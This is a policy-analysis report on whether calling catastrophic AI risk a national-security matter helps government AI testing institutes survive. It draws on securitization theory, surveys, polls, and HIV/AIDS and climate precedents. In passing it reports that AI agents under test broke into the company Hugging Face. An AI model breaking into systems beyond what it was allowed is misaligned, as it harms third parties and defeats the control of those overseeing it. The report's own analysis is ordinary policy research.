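# National-security framing as a survival strategy for work on catastrophic AI risk

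## What does it mean to treat AI risk as national security?

National-security framing means presenting a problem as a threat to the state that its security agencies should handle or help handle. Since 2024 governments have increasingly framed the most serious risks of artificial intelligence this way, and part of the change can be seen in the names of two small public bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain and the United States each announced an "AI Safety Institute" in November 2023. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary,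 re-established the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called CAISI throughout this report). A third name followed in autumn 2026.

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think that work to prevent one needs the language of national security to survive. Governments hostile to regulation, they argue, will still pay for defence against weapons and hackers, and a body with that job can work with intelligence agencies that would otherwise exclude it. Critics think this concedes too much. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used a purported arms race and speculative existential risks to take over decisions about how much danger to human life is acceptable, which belong to democratic politics. Definitions matter here because both camps use words with more than one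 meaning, such as "safety", "security" and "catastrophe".

### Catastrophic risk, safety and security

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ranks crises by how well states can cope with them. Local and regional authorities deal with emergencies and disasters. A catastrophe needs the highest level of state response and at first exceeds even that. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. The primer also counts ruinous economic losses as catastrophes, so its definition is somewhat wider than one based on deaths.

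Such harm could come from misuse, when a person uses a model to build a pathogen or attack a power grid. It could also come from loss of control, when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users in ways they cannot readily stop. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, also includes "systemic" risks, such as mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge. These may prove as serious as any of the others, but they have played little part in the case for the institutes.

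Misuse is easy to explain to a defence ministry. Drexel and Withers took this approach in June 2024, describing many catastrophic AI risks as variants of dangers that the American government already ranked high, such as biological attack and nuclear escalation. Loss of control is harder to explain because it may involve no enemy.

The English words "safety" and "security" mark the same divide, since safety means preventing harm whatever its origin and security means defending against an adversary. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, used aviation as an example in the week of the British renaming. Engineers talk of safety because a machine may be faulty, and airports talk of security because somebody may attack. The group's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) also points out that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both, including in discussions of AI. A translator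 of a Chinese policy document therefore has to choose between "AI safety" and "AI security", and an English reader may mistake the translator's choice for the author's.

The group worried that AISI would now confine itself to harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to ignoring the condition of an aeroplane and asking only who the pilot is. Kyle's examples give the worry some support, since all of them involve somebody who means harm. But "security" can also cover harm that nobody intends. Drexel and Withers, writing for national-security officials, listed loss of control among the technical failures that could lead to catastrophe. They still tied the risk to a particular country, singling out China as an especially likely source of AI catastrophes because of the Communist Party's record of mismanaging crises and censoring news of accidents.

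### How an issue becomes a security issue

In international relations, securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. The standard account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. It examines how people come to treat a danger as a matter of survival, leaving aside whether the danger is real. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the book's argument with page references.

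In securitization theory, an issue may lie outside politics altogether, or it may be political, which means that governments argue about it, legislate on it and spend money on it under the usual rules. To exempt an issue from those rules, a speaker, normally someone with authority such as a minister, must declare that something with a legitimate claim to survival faces an existential threat. This "referent object" is often the state, though it can be an economy, a nation or a species. Where it is humanity or a large group of states, theorists speak of macrosecuritization. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, measures that would normally be out of bounds become legitimate, such as secrecy, emergency powers and the use of force. The audience can be the public or a handful of generals or party leaders. Until it agrees, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

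The theory treats the declaration as an act with consequences of its own, like naming a ship. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of terrorism, which has been used to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, while traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year, have not. Because of such cases, the Copenhagen School, as Buzan, Wæver and their colleagues became known, generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics. Some of their critics reply that certain dangers, above all climate change, are so dire that governments should securitize them if that is what it takes to mobilise the resources. People who defend the security label for AI make much the same argument.

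Kyle's announcement fits the theory only in part. He was a minister speaking at the Munich Security Conference, and he named both a threat and a country to protect from it, but the exceptional measures are missing. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release on the renaming, offers a new team on criminal misuse in partnership with the Home Office and an agreement with the AI company Anthropic about economic opportunities. By the 1998 standard, this is at most a securitizing move. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, would call that standard too theatrical. They hold that security agencies also extend their reach through routine staffing, databases and paperwork, without anyone declaring an emergency. Their account is probably the better guide to a testing institute.

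Some scholars also distinguish threats from risks. Olaf Corry's 2012 article *Securitisation and 'riskification'* contrasts politics aimed at the direct causes of harm with politics aimed at the conditions that make harm possible. The second kind calls for long-term precaution. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies this contrast to AI, adapting a scheme that Rhinard and colleagues developed for climate policy in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (2023).

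| | AI as a threat | AI as a risk | AI as ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers present it | A direct danger to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could one day lead to harm | A matter that government can measure and adjust |
| What they propose | Defence against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | Trade-offs with other goods |
| What becomes acceptable | Secrecy and action without the usual limits | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |

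Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells then coded twenty-five American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and the press. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created to advise the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. The contrast is partly due to the documents' different purposes, since a commission on national security would be expected to write more about armies than a general order would. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also examined whether threat language belongs to Trump's administrations and risk language to Biden's, and judged the evidence inconclusive.

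Their more useful observation is that only some AI policies are likely to need securitization. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have comparable duties, which governments imposed without declaring an existential threat. A regime in which the state registers, monitors and controls every AI system above some level of capability would, they think, probably need securitization first. Much of the institutes' work is closer to the ordinary reporting duties. It needed a security label more because of which governments were in power than because of the nature of the tests.

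Militaries also manage risk. Khlaaf and West trace the first formal risk analyses, which set thresholds for tolerable danger, to the nuclear systems of the Cold War. A security agency can in principle treat AI as a risk to keep within acceptable limits, without having an enemy in mind.

### Name, mandate and authority

Framing AI risk as a national security issue can change a public body's name, what it works on, or who is in charge of the work. Commentators often infer one of these changes from another, often wrongly.

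Kyle's official position was that only the name had changed. In a written statement to the Commons on 24 February 2025, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, he explained that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". Ten days earlier, though, his department had announced the criminal misuse team, and GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the department as adding that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Adding one subject and ruling out others changes more than the name, but how much more depends on how much work AISI had been doing on bias.

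A change of mandate alters what the staff must do, may do and may not do. The American case shows that an institute's name can reveal little about its mandate. Neither of CAISI's later names contains the word "security", so by name alone it looks like a standards office and its British counterpart like the security body. The latest name came after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", an order that Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* presents as an answer to a branding problem. Yet many of the duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* concern security. CAISI is to evaluate capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons,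 and to look for backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems. It is also to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, which is trade policy.

A transfer of authority changes who orders the tests, who sees the results and who decides what happens next. The clearest example is the American executive order of 2 June 2026, which gave security agencies the lead in reviewing the most capable models. In cooperation, by contrast, a civilian institute can borrow an intelligence agency's experts and still run the project. Authority can also leave a civilian institute without going to a security agency. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information, based on an unnamed White House official, that three senior CAISI officials would soon answer to the president's science adviser and the national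 cyber director. Of those two posts, only the cyber director's is in some sense part of the security apparatus.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that the administration's moves that autumn were recasting model safety as a national-security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy. His evidence was the appointment of the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer to Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force". Those appointments are evidence about who has authority, but they do not establish that anyone had changed what CAISI's testers were testing.

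The survival argument is a bet that work on catastrophic AI risk can continue if it gives up its name, keeps most of its mandate, and gives up only as much authority as it can do without. A minister can reverse a name change with a press release, but getting authority back from an intelligence agency is likely to be slower.

### The institutes up to the end of 2024

In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and that November turned it into the AI Safety Institute. GovInsider calls it the first publicly backed institute of its kind in the world. The same month Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration and affirmed that AI could do "catastrophic" harm.

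The United States announced its own institute at the summit. The Biden administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, gives its initial budget as $10 million and its first director as Elizabeth Kelly, who started in February 2024. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily. Like its British counterpart, the institute relied mainly on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. NIST records that the two institutes jointly ran one such test before a model's public release, when both still had "safety" in their names.

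Security had been part of the American programme from the start. Biden's 2023 executive order mostly used the language of risk and regulation, but it listed biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the national-security dangers of AI. In October 2024 Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, which directed the whole of government to work on AI safety. The institute acted on that instruction on 20 November 2024, when it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce (TRAINS), which it would chair.

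NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's founding members as the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency; the Department of Energy, including ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new evaluation methods together, assess national-security risks and carry out red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find how it fails. NIST justified the taskforce partly as a way to keep American leadership in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American inventions.

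All of this happened under Biden, seven months before Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name. The American institute already had a security mandate, and security agencies took part in its meetings, though a civilian body still ran them. The subjects NIST named for TRAINS were nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST left the list open-ended but did not name loss of control.

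## Why would a security label protect the work?

The survival argument has five steps, and each can fail on its own:

1. Defence against attack wins support from both sides of politics, which regulation of technology companies rarely does.
2. Legislatures and finance ministries protect security budgets when they cut others.
3. The label separates catastrophic risk from quarrels over bias and free speech.
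4. A body that works on security gains access to secrets and legal powers.
5. The work therefore outlasts a government hostile to "AI safety".

Supporters have mostly made separate parts of this argument. In the 2024 CNAS primer, Drexel and Withers argued for separating catastrophic risks from two louder debates, about discrimination and human extinction, because the risks were "easily overlooked" between them. They wanted security officials to take up these risks. In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy explained that "safety" had become an awkward word in Washington because some people now took it to include emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue". The group thought the US institute could safely follow its British counterpart in replacing "safety" with "security" if it kept testing for technical failures as well as misuse. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for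 Responsible Innovation (ARI), was also unworried about the name. Chris MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him as saying, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on."

Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer and critic of the security framing, gives the fullest account of the political bargain. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he expected "very little Republican appetite to regulate a commercial technology" and suspected that safety advocates hoped Republicans would be keener to make a strategic capability safe and reliable. In *No More Neutral Experts*, he recalls that in 2023, before the renamings, advocates were already talking to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big tech. AI safety has since acquired a reputation as a Biden-era form of technology regulation, which the security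 label could also help it shed.

### Politicians, budgets and powers

Some evidence from Congress supports the claim about parties. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites bipartisan bills in both chambers to write CAISI into law, and a letter in which the House committee on China gave CAISI a role in preparing for national-security risks from Chinese AI. But bipartisan backing did not depend on the word "security". Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that a House committee approved a bipartisan bill in 2024 that would have given the American institute a new name built around "advancement".

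Lutnick himself gave a reason to doubt that a security label would protect the work. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Security* quotes his complaint, made when he took "safety" out of the institute's name, that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". An official who suspects that "safety" is a cover for regulation can suspect the same of "security". The label will persuade him only if he believes that the people using it have changed their goals.

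The budget claim looks even weaker in the American case. The Federation of American Scientists calls CAISI's funding "precarious" and puts it at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. CAISI had security duties throughout, so those alone did not bring in much money. The British institute's larger budget can't simply be credited to its new name either, since Britain may have funded it more generously from the beginning.

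Some of this work requires access to secrets, because only somebody cleared to know how a nuclear weapon works can judge whether a model's answer about one is accurate enough to be dangerous. A security label doesn't necessarily bring legal powers, though. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the June 2026 order as relying on voluntary cooperation, with no formal requirements for developers.

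The public may also resist the use of such powers. In early 2026, contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the government threatened to penalise the company. In a Morning Consult (2026) poll of 1,976 American adults on 25 February, 47% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 29% called it necessary for national security. The poll also found that 45% opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, while 35% were in favour. In the terms of securitization theory, a speaker had invoked security, but much of the audience did not accept the exceptional measure.

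### What security professionals think

The label is meant mainly for people who work in or near the security agencies. There was little public data on what they thought about AI until 2026, when the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed them. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST sent 350 invitations and that 111 people completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July, sixteen of them in interviews. IST recruited through its professional networks and suggestions from other participants, and offered each person $150. About 87% of respondents had worked for the American government or still did, with a median of ten years' service, and 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy.

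When asked for the three greatest threats from advanced AI, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries. Automated disinformation came next at 51%, followed by weaknesses in the AI systems' own cybersecurity and humans gradually ceding agency to AI, both at 39%. The median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Among respondents who gave both an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe and the highest risk they would tolerate, 61% gave an estimate at or above that limit.

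IST's publicity made some of this sound firmer than it was. The press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), reports that "33% expected" a loss of control, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Tkeshelashvili saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which a 33% median does not support.

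The sample is the larger problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that people recruited this way may be unusually interested in AI risk, and all the respondents were American. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, paid for the survey and was a partner in the project. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The survey's timing also matters. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying it took place after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and before news that AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the company Hugging Face.

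Even allowing generously for selection bias, the results suggest that loss of control is less foreign to this audience than one might expect, though it comes well behind misuse. Ceding agency made the top three about half as often as adversaries did, so a programme that depends on these people's support will probably find its misuse work easier to defend than its work on loss of control. An institute with good testers would also have something to offer them, because many respondents said that government lacked the expertise to check the companies' claims.

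Private sympathy may not turn into political help. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 93% of the 42 respondents who completed the cybersecurity questions favoured mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI. Yet IST observes that such agreement in an anonymous survey has not produced broad public calls for regulation. IST also never asked respondents to judge the same proposal under two names, so the survey does not show that the word "security" made them receptive.

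A second project with the same funder, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), shows how advocates can describe loss of control in security language. It drew on workshops with more than 300 people and uses a formula familiar to security planners, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Weak oversight of a powerful AI system counts as a vulnerability. If people then lose control of the system, the system itself becomes the threat, so on paper the formula applies even without a foreign enemy.

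### What voters respond to

A clean test of the label would describe the same policy to two random groups of voters, using security language for one group and safety language for the other. Few, if any, such experiments have been published. The nearest substitute is a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The pollster is an advocacy group, the sample came from opt-in web panels, and the stated margin of error is 4.2 points.

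| Proposal | All voters in favour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Writing CAISI into law | 64% | 67% | 66% |

Of the eight questions about federal oversight in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the one about national security drew the least support. On these figures, the security wording had less support among Democrats and independents than the question about safety review, while Republicans answered the two almost identically.

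That reading could easily be wrong. The same people answered all the questions, each proposal came with its own objections, and the national-security item ended by asking about support for "government safety testing". Still, the figures make it hard to argue that Republican voters are put off by the word "safety".

ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026, points the same way. In a question that said President Trump was considering the idea, 77% backed testing for national-security risks before release. Asked to choose between two quotations, 71% preferred the promise of Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, to "make sure that things stay safe". The view of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, that the private sector should be left to "cook" drew 12%. Neither question separates the effect of the wording from that of the politician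 attached to it. The poll also found that 81% would let the government delay a release if security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat. This suggests the experts' authority may matter, though the question offered no other kind of expert for comparison.

Separating catastrophic risk from everyday harms may be a mistake with voters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group. The strongest themes were jobs and children. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that tested scripts about AI risk in July and August 2026. Warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals fairly well and conservatives hardly at all. The researchers then replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which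 made catastrophic risk plausible to both groups. Their most successful script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, and discussed catastrophe only later.

These were small qualitative sessions, and the researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds. Still, a script that moves from everyday harms to catastrophe does the opposite of what Drexel and Withers recommended for officials. Appealing to rivalry with China also has limits. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, reports consistent support for rules even at the risk of losing America's lead.

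If voters already support testing under either name, any protection the label offers must come from its effect on a much smaller group, the ministers, legislators and officials who decide whether a testing body continues. Nobody has polled them on the wording, but their actions in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence.

### Could the prediction make itself true?

Leicht wrote his objection in March 2025, a week after the "Superintelligence Strategy" paper proposed that great powers deter one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does, to mean any shift of AI capabilities, or decisions about them, from civilian and commercial hands to the national-security world. Many people in AI policy treated that shift as inevitable, and Leicht thought they were helping to cause it.

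He argues that several groups have a reason to predict that the security agencies will get involved in AI. Leading AI companies can use close ties with government to keep out newer rivals, defence start-ups want contracts, and safety advocates want Republican support. Others then rewrite their proposals to fit the prediction. Money and staff follow, and the prediction comes true without any debate over whether it should. He jokingly cites the renaming of a safety institute as an example of this kind of adjustment.

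Leicht added that politicians had shown little interest in securitisation. Private investors were already paying for AI development, and a government takeover would be expensive and would anger the technology executives in Trump's coalition. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he could easily have called it a military triumph, but he talked mostly about civilian uses. Leicht also thought securitisation was irreversible, because secrets, contracts and budget lines are hard to take back. He conceded that an external shock could change the politics.

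Fifteen months later, his scepticism about appetite looked half right. The June 2026 order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, treats AI as a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the order gives the National Security Agency a deciding role. House Republicans were comfortable with the language, and their Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to promote innovation and strengthen cyber defences. The think tank IAPS welcomed it as growing recognition that frontier AI is a national-security challenge. By then there was real appetite for involving security agencies, but the order still showed none of the appetite for binding rules on companies that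 advocates had hoped the label would create.

It is much less clear whether the advocates' talk brought this about. Claude Mythos arrived in April 2026, about eight weeks before the order, and was the sort of shock Leicht had allowed for. The order's emphasis on cyber defence fits a reaction to that model at least as well as it fits years of advocacy. But CAISI and TRAINS already had security duties, and officials who wanted to act quickly had a vocabulary and some testers ready. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

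If Mythos would have made the government want testers even without the security label, an American safety institute that refused the label in early 2025 would have had to hold out for only a little over a year. That would make the label less valuable than it seemed at the time. But an institute can lose its staff in a year, and nobody in early 2025 knew the wait would be short.

### A break-even comparison

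A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much protection the label must provide for the argument to hold. The full value of the work, under its old name and mandate, counts as 1. Suppose that with the label the work has a 90% chance of surviving a hostile government but keeps only 60% of its value, because some subjects are dropped and some results become secret. Suppose the label also does harm elsewhere, for instance by feeding an arms race, and that this harm is 0.10. The formula subtracts the harm whether or not the institute survives, since a race may continue after the institute has closed.

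With the label, the expected value is 0.90 × 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.44. Without it, suppose the work has a 40% chance of surviving and keeps its full value, which gives 0.40, so the label is slightly better. If the label preserves only 50% of the work's value instead of 60%, the expected value with it drops to 0.35 and the label is worse, even though the institute is still more than twice as likely to survive with it.

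| Quantity | Invented value | The label loses if the value is | Later sections that inform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with the label | 90% | below about 83% | HIV/AIDS and climate; the British and American institutes |
| Survival without it | 40% | above 44% | HIV/AIDS and climate; other possible labels |
| Value kept | 60% | below about 56% | The two institutes; access to intelligence; what the evaluations test |
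| Outside cost | 0.10 | above 0.14 | Secrecy; the race with China |

Each threshold applies only if the other three quantities keep their invented values. The margins are thin because of the values chosen for the example, and somebody who puts the chance of survival without the label at 10% will find the choice easy. Whether an institute survives determines only one line of the table. Access to intelligence agencies could raise the value kept, perhaps above what a civilian body could have achieved alone, while evaluations aimed mainly at foreign models could lower it.

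Harms to outsiders are the hardest to measure because they fall on people who never dealt with the institutes. Khlaaf and West give the example of military safety standards, which can set precedents for civilian systems, so a threshold relaxed in the name of security may spread to infrastructure the public uses every day. If Leicht is right that the move cannot be undone, an advantage as narrow as 0.44 to 0.40 would be a poor reason to make it.

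The figure in the row for survival without the label depends on which alternative is assumed. An institute that drops "safety" could choose a name other than "security". If a duller name such as "standards" had given the work a 60% chance of surviving with its full value, that name would have scored 0.60, higher than either "safety" or "security".

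## Did the label protect HIV/AIDS and climate work?

Before AI risk, campaigners and officials presented HIV/AIDS and climate change as security threats, and both cases have run long enough to show results. The people who linked AIDS to security wanted attention and money, and spending rose sharply afterwards. Climate change is the harder test of whether the label protects work, because the American military treated it as a security problem for a quarter of a century and then came under a defence secretary who despised the subject.

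### AIDS before the Security Council

In January 2000 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AIDS, a debate about the disease's effect on peace and security in Africa. Richard Holbrooke, President Clinton's ambassador to the UN, had put it on the agenda. He had to overcome opposition from Russia and China, whose representatives sat through the meeting in silence, according to a press report cited in Rushton's 2009 conference paper, *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System*.

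Supporters of the link between AIDS and security argued that the disease would kill soldiers and officials in the worst-hit states, leave a generation of orphans and weaken peacekeeping forces. They also had a practical motive. Rushton quotes the scholar Dennis Altman, who observed that a health issue belongs to a single ministry, often one with little political clout, but moves far up a government's agenda when it is treated as a security issue.

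That July the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1308 (2000)*, whose title linked AIDS to "international peacekeeping operations". Its measures were mild. The Council encouraged UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on the disease, to work with interested states on profiles of their prevention and treatment policies, and expressed "keen interest" in more discussion of access to treatment. Peter Piot, the head of UNAIDS, said in 2005 that the resolution had transformed how the world saw AIDS, though by his own account the Council had said only that the disease "may pose a risk" to stability if it spread unchecked.

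Rushton doubts that the UN Security Council's members really accepted the claim that AIDS was a security threat. He found that their scepticism had, if anything, grown over time. UNAIDS used security arguments but relied more on other arguments. When the General Assembly held a special session on AIDS in 2001, speakers said very little about security.

### Who can take credit for the money?

According to UNAIDS, spending on HIV programmes in low- and middle-income countries rose about sixfold between 2001 and 2007. The timing is consistent with the security label having helped, but several other things happened in the same few years. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a year of combination treatment for about $350, when patented drugs cost more than $10,000 a year in rich countries. At that price, donors could afford to keep large numbers of people alive.

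Religious advocacy was also changing Republican minds. The evangelical preacher Franklin Graham held a conference on AIDS in Washington in 2002, where Jesse Helms, a conservative senator who had long opposed spending on the disease, said he was sorry to have done so little. A year later President Bush proposed $15 billion over five years for the AIDS programme PEPFAR, which he called "a work of mercy".

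The label probably contributed something. Rushton mentions research suggesting that security arguments affected the Bush administration's AIDS policies. As late as 2006, Piot and Richard Feachem, who ran the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, were calling HIV an extraordinary threat to national security. Both men depended on donor governments and presumably had some idea of what persuaded them. Still, nobody has isolated the label's effect, and with cheap drugs and religious advocacy also driving the increase, it is hard to credit the label with more than a modest share.

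In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe accepted that the security label could bring the disease attention and resources. But he worried that it would also move the response away from civil society and towards military and intelligence organisations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV.

Elbe also saw a problem in the reasoning itself. If AIDS matters because it weakens states, a government has grounds to treat its soldiers and its elite first. Foreign donors have grounds to help only where their own interests are at stake, so their support may stop when those interests change. Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat also undermines efforts to persuade people to see HIV as a normal illness. Elbe called this an ethical dilemma that securitization theory could not resolve. He hoped that people who knew of the dangers could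 at least present AIDS as a security issue in ways that reduced them.

If Rushton is right, the dilemma was milder in practice than in theory, because health and development remained the main reasons for acting. That limits both the harm the label could have done and the credit it deserves. The security case also weakened over time. Rushton cites a series of later studies that re-examined the claims about crumbling armies and failing states, and many of them found the evidence weak. A campaign that had relied on those claims alone would have been in trouble by about 2006.

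### Deudney's case against environmental security

The argument over the environment began earlier, at the end of the Cold War, when several American writers proposed widening "national security" to include environmental damage. CNAS's *Reading Old Magazines* (2009) presents Jessica Tuchman Mathews's "Redefining Security" and a 1990 article by the political scientist Daniel Deudney as the two sides of the debate. Deudney published a shorter version of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991, after Congress adopted a $200 million proposal to use military facilities for environmental research.

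He argued that the two problems have little in common. Disease and accidents also kill people, but nobody calls them threats to security, and if every cause of harm counts as one, the word "security" stops being useful. War is deliberate, whereas pollution is mostly a side effect of ordinary activity, and its causes and victims rarely follow national borders. The remedies also differ, because armies are secretive, hierarchical and staffed by people trained to kill, while repairing the environment means changing how everyone farms, builds houses and treats waste.

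Deudney understood that many people used the word "security" simply to create urgency, and he thought this would backfire. Public alarm fades, and crash programmes are often bad, as Americans had found in the energy crisis of the 1970s. National feeling also depends on having foreigners to blame, so Americans might come to care more about deforestation in Brazil than in their own country, which would make international agreements harder to reach. He also doubted that scarcity would lead to many wars, since trade had become a cheaper way to get resources than conquest.

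The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports that Marc Levy, another sceptic, thought a security alarm might draw Congress's attention to the costs of acting as well as to the problem. He thought the American response to the thinning ozone layer in the late 1980s had worked so well partly because people saw the thinning as a matter of public health and hazardous chemicals.

### An experiment on the security message

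Deudney mostly feared what would happen if the security appeal succeeded. Myers and colleagues (2012) tested how readers reacted to it. In December 2010 they randomly assigned a nationally representative online sample of 1,127 Americans to read one of three news articles about climate change. Each article was about 610 words long and had the same structure, but one stressed the environment, another public health and the third national security. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful and on those that made them angry. The researchers had already sorted the readers into six groups by their views on climate change, from "Alarmed" to "Dismissive".

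Across the whole sample, the security article produced the least hope and the most anger, while the health article produced the most hope and the least anger. The Doubtful and the Dismissive, the conservative-leaning readers the security message was supposed to win over, reacted worst to it, and it made them angrier than either of the other articles did. The two sentences that angered them most in all three articles were about national security, and one simply reported that the Pentagon considered global warming a key issue. Myers and colleagues suggested that these readers may have felt that someone was co-opting a value they cared about, or may not have believed the claim.

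The finding is only suggestive. The two sceptical groups had 352 people, so if random assignment spread them evenly, only about 110 read the security article. Clicking on a sentence is also very different from opposing a policy, and a general might have persuaded people whom an unsigned article annoyed.

Later work has not settled the matter. One experiment found that presenting climate change as a national or economic security issue could affect support for clean energy. In 2021 there was still little research on the security message. Other researchers argue that such studies probably overstate the effect of any framing, because outside an experiment people also hear from organised climate change deniers.

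### The Pentagon's climate work in 2025

Officials were a more receptive audience than the Dismissive. Floodlight's *Pentagon retreats from climate fight even as heat and storms slam troops* recounts that the Defense Department wrote its first climate strategy in 1998 and declared global warming a national-security issue a decade later. The label survived Trump's first term. In 2017, according to Axios' *Dozens of Republicans side with Dems on climate vote*, 46 House Republicans helped defeat an attempt to strip a defence bill of wording that called climate change a "direct threat" to national security. James Mattis, then the defence secretary, wanted the whole government to respond to climate change.

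President Biden went much further, issuing an order on climate and national security in 2021, and his Pentagon asked for $5 billion for climate initiatives in its 2024 budget. Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office. In February 2025 his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, named climate programmes as an early target for cuts. WFAE's *Among the Trump administration's first Pentagon cuts* (2025) quotes him saying the department was not in the business of "solving the global thermostat".

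The next month the Pentagon cancelled 91 studies to save $30 million. Some dealt with subjects such as extremism and disinformation, although the Honolulu Star-Advertiser described them all as climate studies in its headline, *Pentagon axes 91 climate studies Hegseth spurns as ‘crap’* (2025). Two former officials quoted in Scientific American's *Pentagon Starts Purging Climate Change Measures* said the department also searched its outside contracts for the word "climate", intending to end all related work.

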